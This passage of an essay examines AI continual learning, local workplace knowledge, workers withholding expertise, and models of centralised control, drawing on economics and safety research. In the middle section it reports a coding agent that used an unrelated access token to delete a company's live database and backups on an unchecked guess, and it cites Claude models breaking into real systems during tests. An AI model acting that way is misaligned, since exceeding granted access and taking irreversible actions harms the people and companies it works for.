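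*Continual learning* means continuing to learn from new experience without losing earlier knowledge. Besides forgetting, a network can gradually lose its ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of image-sorting tasks. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Regularly resetting a few of the least-used parts of the network prevented this decline. These networks were far smaller than today's language models, which may not lose the ability as quickly.

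Storing a safety rule in a written note has a clear advantage over storing it in the model's weights. Adding another note doesn't erase the rule, and a supervisor can check that it is still there.

### Whether one model can know enough

In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue that continual learning is necessary however large models become. They claim that for many problems the world is far larger and more complex than any agent in it, so the agent can't store the right action for every situation and must approximate. More computing power doesn't solve this, because better sensors bring in more data and the world also contains people and other machines, whose behaviour becomes more complex as their own computers improve. An agent of limited size should therefore keep adjusting to the part of the world it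 is in now.

Suppose an agent can remember only one rule about which of two valves to close first. It alternates between two plants that need opposite orders, with 100 shutdowns at each before it moves. If it never changes its rule, it is wrong half the time, but if it switches after each mistake, it is wrong only once per move, or 1% of the time. Continuing to learn greatly reduces its errors even though neither plant changes.

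Defenders of central training can reply that a general model doesn't need to know every site in advance, because it can learn what it needs when it arrives. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 showed that a language model with fixed weights could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. A model given the right notes could likewise follow one order at the first plant and the opposite order at the second. On this view, central training only has to supply the ability to learn quickly.

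The reply seems right about storage. The unwritten exceptions at one plant might fill only a few pages, and current models can read far more than that at once, even though no single model could hold all the world's local knowledge. A skill with thousands of fine distinctions is harder to store and may need training as well as notes. But for much of the knowledge that matters to safety, the difficulty is obtaining it, and a larger or more adaptable model would still need a source.

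Both sides of this argument also judge an agent by its average performance. The agent that switches its rule is wrong only 1% of the time, but it learns about each move by making a mistake, and that mistake could burst a pipe before the agent switches.

### Where the first mistake is too many

Even in software, a mistake may be harder to undo than it looks. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, described how an agent had deleted his company's live database in nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a *staging environment*, a separate copy of a system that developers use for testing. When some login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the command to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

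The volume held live customer records. Staff had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the same command deleted them too. Railway later restored the data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits the sequence of events.

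The agent didn't know local facts such as what the volume held and where its backups were. A competent contractor on their first day wouldn't have known these things either, but would have asked before deleting anything. As with most of the driverless-car failures, better general judgement would have made up for the missing local knowledge. The accident also shows that an agent can't assume it is safe to experiment just because it is working in software, since whether a mistake can be undone depends on how each company has set up its systems.

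An agent can also give too little weight to evidence about where it is. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) found that Claude models that broke into real systems during security tests had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

Where trial and error is unacceptable, an agent can practise in a simulation, but this works only if the simulation includes the danger. A simulator built from the chemical works' drawings would still include the relief line that contractors removed years ago. The agent could repeatedly close the outlet valve first without harm and wrongly learn that this was safe.

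Engineers can partly solve this by varying the simulation. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube entirely in simulation, while randomly changing friction, the size of the cube and many other properties. The system then adapted to a real hand whose exact properties it had not been trained on, though it solved only 20% of the hardest scrambles. An agent could similarly practise on simulated plants where the drawings are sometimes wrong. It could learn to prefer a shutdown order that is safe with or without the relief line, but only if someone had thought to vary the relief line in the simulation.

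In *shadow operation*, the agent receives live data from the real site and recommends actions, while people keep control and do the job as before. This could help with the outlet valve, which nobody thinks to ask about. If the agent recommended closing that valve first and the crew did something else, the record would show the disagreement without any harm to the pipe, and somebody could then ask the crew why.

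Shadow operation tests an agent only on the situations that arise during the trial. A plant that shuts down twice a year might produce one useful disagreement between agent and crew in six months, and a summer trial would not show how the agent handles a gauge that reads low in frost. Agreement doesn't prove the agent is safe either, because an agent trained on a crew's records can share the crew's mistakes.

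Asking staff is quicker, and the agent doesn't have to wait for a shutdown. An open question such as "What should I know about this unit?" may get a thin answer, because people forget to mention what they take for granted. A question about a specific disagreement is easier to answer. If the crew can't explain why they avoid closing the valve first, the works can inspect the pipe before anyone changes the order.

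Some disagreements will come from things the agent can't detect. Shaw recalls visiting a chemical plant that had just moved its monitoring into a central control room. The managers had less control than they expected, because experienced operators had been walking around the plant and noticing trouble from a change in a sound or a whiff of oil. An agent shadowing those operators through the plant's instruments would sometimes see them slow a pump for no visible reason. It could ask them why and add the answer to its notes, but it would still have no way to smell the oil next time.

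## Who gives up local knowledge and who then decides, 2023 to 2026

An agent that asks operators why they slowed a pump will learn something only if they are willing to answer. Hayek argued that it is hard to get local facts to a centre. The economist Leonid Hurwicz added that people may have good reasons not to tell the centre the truth, a problem that faster networks don't solve.

In 1960 Hurwicz described economic institutions as games in which people send messages to one another or to a "message center", and a fixed rule determines who gets what based on those messages, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*. The Irish Times' *Three share Nobel prize* gives an example of what can go wrong. A company could profitably provide a service for $150 but says it needs $200. A customer would pay up to $170 but offers $100. Both would gain from a price of $160, but the deal may fall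 through because each has a reason to lie. In 1972 Hurwicz introduced *incentive compatibility*, a property of rules that make honest reporting the best choice for each person.

People at a workplace can have similar reasons to keep quiet. An operator who admits to departing from procedure may be disciplined. This could help explain why one chemical company's error reports suggested a much lower rate of departures than its operators did. An operator who explains how to do the job well may be helping to train a replacement.

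### Whether workers are hiding what they know

Several press reports in 2026 described this second fear. *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, 2026) reported that workers were withholding expertise from colleagues because companies might use it to train AI. *The question behind AI panic* (Trattner, 2026) argued that people may also hide how much faster AI makes them. In *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Dan Adika, who runs the software company WalkMe, said that helping to build a "company brain" is "putting a sword on your neck". He thought a manager could then cut a team of ten to three, two to make decisions and one to check the AI's work.

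The headlines overstate the evidence behind these reports. WalkMe surveyed 2,037 workers, but the reported results cover their confidence with AI and whether they had exaggerated their skills, not whether they withheld knowledge. Lichtenberg even suggests that overconfident workers may hand over their expertise too readily.

Information Age's *Knowledge gatekeeping now rife in the workplace* reports on a survey published in November 2025 by the Adaptavist Group, a technology company. More than a third of respondents said they were hoarding expertise because they feared AI would replace them, and just under 40% were reluctant to train colleagues in their own strengths. These motives are self-reported, and workers were guarding their expertise long before AI. Strong fear of replacement also seems fairly rare. In most of Gallup's nationally representative US surveys between 2023 and early 2026,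 only 3% to 4% of workers thought new technology was very likely to eliminate their job within five years.

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from older habits. In a preliminary paper, *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed each of 1,039 American workers one of two short videos about AI at work. Only one video explained that companies can train AI on recordings of employees doing their jobs. Workers who saw it were more reluctant to document their methods, record a demonstration or accept more monitoring, and an index of such refusals was 35% higher among them. They were also somewhat more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could be due to chance.

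All of this concerned what people said they would do, but Cullen and colleagues also asked participants for actual permission to train an AI survey-taker on the answers they had just given. Participants earned money by taking surveys, so this could have threatened some of their income. Nearly everyone agreed anyway, and the video reduced agreement by only about 3%. Giving away one survey is a much smaller loss than giving away the skills of a main job, but the result is a reason not to treat stated intentions as behaviour.

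Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, asked 61 professionals to handle a simulated problem from their line of work. Human resources staff, for example, dealt with an employee who complained about a manager but didn't want the complaint filed. Participants wrote down their decision and reasoning, then discussed the case with two simulated coworkers. A language model turned the written answers and the discussion into a reusable "skill", which participants could correct before deciding whether to share it. Of the 31 people whose skill was for other professionals, 30 agreed to share it, compared with 23 of the 30 whose skill was for AI systems.

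People were less willing to share with AI, but about three-quarters still agreed. They might be more guarded at work, because the skill came from an invented case and sharing it posed little threat to anyone's job. Much local knowledge is passed on in conversation, but those who agreed to share with AI were less likely to release their conversations than their written work, partly because they worried about sensitive information and missing context.

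### When keeping quiet pays

Cullen and colleagues also built a model of why a sensible worker might withhold knowledge. A company first records people at work and trains an AI on the records. It then renegotiates their pay, and by this time it can get some of the work done without them:

later wage = worker's bargaining share × (worker's output − AI's output without the worker)

Suppose a worker produces 100 units and can bargain for half of what they add. Without the AI, their wage is 50. If the AI can produce 60 units alone, the worker adds only 40, and the wage falls to 20. The wage is zero if the AI produces more than the worker. By hiding enough to hold the AI's output at 20, the worker could keep a wage of 40, although hiding takes effort. The company can lose too, because workers who hide their methods produce less now and leave it with a weaker AI later. In some cases, the company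 would do better to promise not to train on their records.

About 70% of the workers asked liked the idea of owning their data and selling it individually. In the model, selling individually could backfire when two operators know the same things, because the company needs to buy from only one of them. Neither can charge much, and whoever sells weakens the other's position. Workers in the model do better if they own the data together and bargain as a group, though the model leaves out disagreements within the group.

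Warnings about danger may be easier to obtain than the model implies. An operator at the chemical works who kept quiet about the outlet valve might be standing beside the pipe when it burst, and giving one warning would hardly make the operator replaceable. An operator about to retire has even less to lose by explaining it. Operators have more reason to withhold the everyday judgement that makes experienced staff worth employing, such as knowing how bad a night must be before waking the manager.

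Experts who are willing to help can make an AI system much more accurate. In The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), Sarah O'Connor reports that the investment firm Bridgewater tried using general models to pick out relevant financial news. The models were right only about half the time, and better instructions didn't help. A smaller model that Bridgewater fine-tuned with its own experts' help was right about 85% of the time. O'Connor concludes that companies whose workers don't trust them will struggle to build such systems. Participants in Song's experiment likewise expected to be more willing to share knowledge with AI if they received credit and kept some control over its use.

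### A model of headquarters and two managers

If staff hand over their knowledge, the company no longer needs to leave decisions with them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, modelled when it should take those decisions away. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. Each party chooses how much effort to put into things that no contract can fully specify, such as learning a neighbourhood's tastes. They then bargain over the proceeds. A manager who owns her café could keep running it if she fell out with headquarters, so she can bargain for more and has more reason to learn about her customers.

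The model divides the proceeds by the *Shapley value*, which pays each party the average of what it would add across every order in which the three could join the business. In half of the orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she could produce alone, because the managers can't work together without headquarters. In one-sixth she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in one-third she joins last.

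The table shows the return on a little extra effort by a manager, scaled so that the return is 1 when she works with headquarters and uses only her own café.

| Who is working together | Weight | Headquarters owns both cafés | Each manager owns a café |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/3 | Same as under local ownership | Same as under central ownership |
| One manager and headquarters | 1/6 | λ | 1 |
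| One manager alone | 1/2 | 0 | α |

The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more her effort produces when headquarters runs the two cafés together. The other quantity, α, is the fraction she could achieve without headquarters. Central ownership gives her a stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to:

λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager alone could achieve a fifth of what she achieves with headquarters, α is 0.2 and the threshold is 1.6, so coordination would have to make her effort more than 60% more productive. If she could achieve nothing alone, any coordination gain would be enough. Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so exceeding the threshold guarantees that central ownership produces more overall. Central ownership can still be better below the threshold if headquarters' effort matters enough.

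This changes if a manager's knowledge can't be transferred. Even if headquarters owned both cafés, it couldn't run the second one well without the second manager's knowledge, so working with only the first manager would bring no coordination gain. The λ in the table becomes 1. Headquarters then has the same incentive under either arrangement, while each manager has a stronger incentive if she owns her café. Control should therefore stay local, however much the chain might gain from coordination if the knowledge could be transferred.

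The threshold for λ also depends on how many sites headquarters can follow. In a larger version of the model with similar managers and α again at 0.2, a chain of 100 sites needs a λ above about 4.8 if headquarters can follow only 25 of them, but only above about 1.2 if AI lets headquarters follow all 100.

### What the model takes for granted

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that AI will make local knowledge transferable. Their supporting examples include Walmart's sales data and systems that learn from experts' work, such as the customer support model. But Walmart's data is mostly explicit local knowledge, and the support model learned from millions of chats. Neither example shows that a company could obtain the unrecorded reason for an odd valve sequence. They wrote the chapter for a book about AI that can do all human cognitive work, so its conclusion depends on that premise.

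The paper's historical evidence shows that companies were already centralising decisions before modern AI. In the 1980s, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies had a computer system that told each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. One of its founders said that managers were there to carry out the plan, not to make it. The system worked from sales forecasts, without copying everything the managers knew, so a headquarters may take over decisions while important local knowledge stays with local managers. The paper's model measures output and leaves out accidents, so higher output in the model doesn't mean safer operation.

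The economist Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replied that AI can carry knowledge from the centre to local operators. A franchise's headquarters has plenty of tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions already follow a manual. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand or manage stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can decentralize decisions in this way, but still expect central control to prevail where sites depend heavily on one another.

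The clinics in Nairobi fit Goldfarb's account better, because clinical officers there got medical knowledge from a general model and could still overrule it. But Goldfarb's argument depends on wide access to AI, and it concerns knowledge that starts at the centre. A headquarters doesn't learn about an unusual pipe at one plant by spreading that knowledge.

In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu had already raised a deeper objection to AI planning. He argued that Hayek was mainly concerned with how people adapt to change, so his case is as much about creating information as about using it. Even if an AI could process everything the market now processes, much useful knowledge would not exist until someone on the spot had responded to something new. Acemoglu also worried that AI centralises information, since a few companies develop the leading models and many people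 may come to rely on the same one. He therefore thought keeping decisions decentralised might require regulation, which Hayek's followers usually oppose.

His first point applies to a site. Even if a company recorded everything its crew knows today, somebody would still have to notice when a contractor changes a pipe and work out what the change means. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's own model, taking ownership away can weaken a manager's reason to learn about local conditions, so centralising existing knowledge can reduce how much new knowledge people gather.

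Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list conditions that favour local control. People may remain better at noticing certain sights, sounds and feelings, and at handling rare situations for which there is little data. A local decision-maker can act when a connection is slow or fails. Laws may require a human decision, and people may prefer one. They expect AI's limitations to affect a shrinking share of the economy. Even if they are right, that share is a poor guide to safety, because a rare decision during a shutdown can matter more than thousands of routine ones.

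### When junior staff no longer learn the job

Local knowledge also has to survive staff turnover. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models people who spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Novices do routine tasks for experts and accept lower pay because they learn by watching. When they become experts, they have either the best skill they observed or a better one they invented. In the model, if machines do the routine tasks, novices meet fewer experts and some skills disappear.

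In this model, companies automate too much because they save money now while a later generation bears the loss. Novices can't prevent this by paying for training, because they have no money. If automation goes far enough, tacit knowledge gradually disappears and growth stops.

Ide estimates the effect of moderate automation on long-run growth in income per person:

loss of annual growth = (1 + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *a* × *x*^(1/θ))^(θ/*T*)]

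Here *g* is the normal growth rate of 2% a year, *a* is the share of junior tasks that AI takes over, and *x* is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, which Ide puts at 65%. *T*, the number of years in each career stage, is 20, and θ, which describes how much experts' skills vary, is 0.5. Automating 5% of junior tasks lowers annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35. At 30%, the slower growth would cancel out a one-off gain of 7% from AI within 20 years.

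These are rough calculations about national income. They leave out any new ideas that AI might produce, and they can't be converted into accident rates. But the mechanism would work the same way at a plant. A new operator who walks the site with a veteran may learn which smell means trouble, and will lose that chance if an AI agent inspects the site through instruments instead.

AI advice can partly replace the missing training, but Ide finds it can make novices less willing to learn by doing, because they expect help later. In Ide's model, tools that help novices do their tasks better without taking over those tasks avoid this trade-off.

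The evidence that this is already happening varies in quality. Ide cites a study in which employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13%, while older workers' employment held steady or rose. That finding is evidence of fewer chances to learn rather than of lost skill. Ide also cites Matthew Beane's research, which found that junior staff's practical skills weakened after automated tools arrived in finance and robots arrived in surgery.

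People who already have a skill can lose it too. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves operators to handle the hardest situations while taking away the practice they need to handle them. The most relevant recent evidence comes from doctors who use AI to spot growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload might explain some of the fall, but the doctors were experienced and the period was only a few months.

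Evidence from office work is weaker. HRD's *Many workers fear AI dependency more than job loss* cites research in which people's confidence in AI was one of the strongest predictors of whether they thought critically about its output. That finding is about attention, and someone who stops checking may still have the skill to check. Studies of plant operators who supervise modern AI agents would be more useful than either kind of evidence.

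### Losing the source and the check together

Experienced staff supply local knowledge to an AI system and also notice when it goes wrong, so cutting their jobs is risky because it removes both the knowledge and the checking. Suppose, for illustration, that each member of Adika's team of ten has an independent 20% chance of noticing a particular local error. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 89%, but this falls to 49% if three people remain and 20% if only one does the checking. Real colleagues share habits and blind spots, as the crew at Texas City did, so ten people give less protection than this suggests. The three who remain may also get worse at noticing errors if they rarely do the work themselves.

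Shadow operation has the same weakness, because it needs a crew that still does the job independently. Once the agent is in charge, new records mostly show its own decisions.

A company can sometimes bring the knowledge back. O'Connor reports that Ford rehired veteran engineers when its automated quality systems performed poorly, and had them train the systems to do better. Ford could do this because the engineers were still available and knew what was wrong. At the chemical works, an agent that had learned from the logs might use the safe valve order for years after the last person who understood it had retired. If somebody then changed the order to match the drawings, nobody left at the works would know that the change was unsafe.
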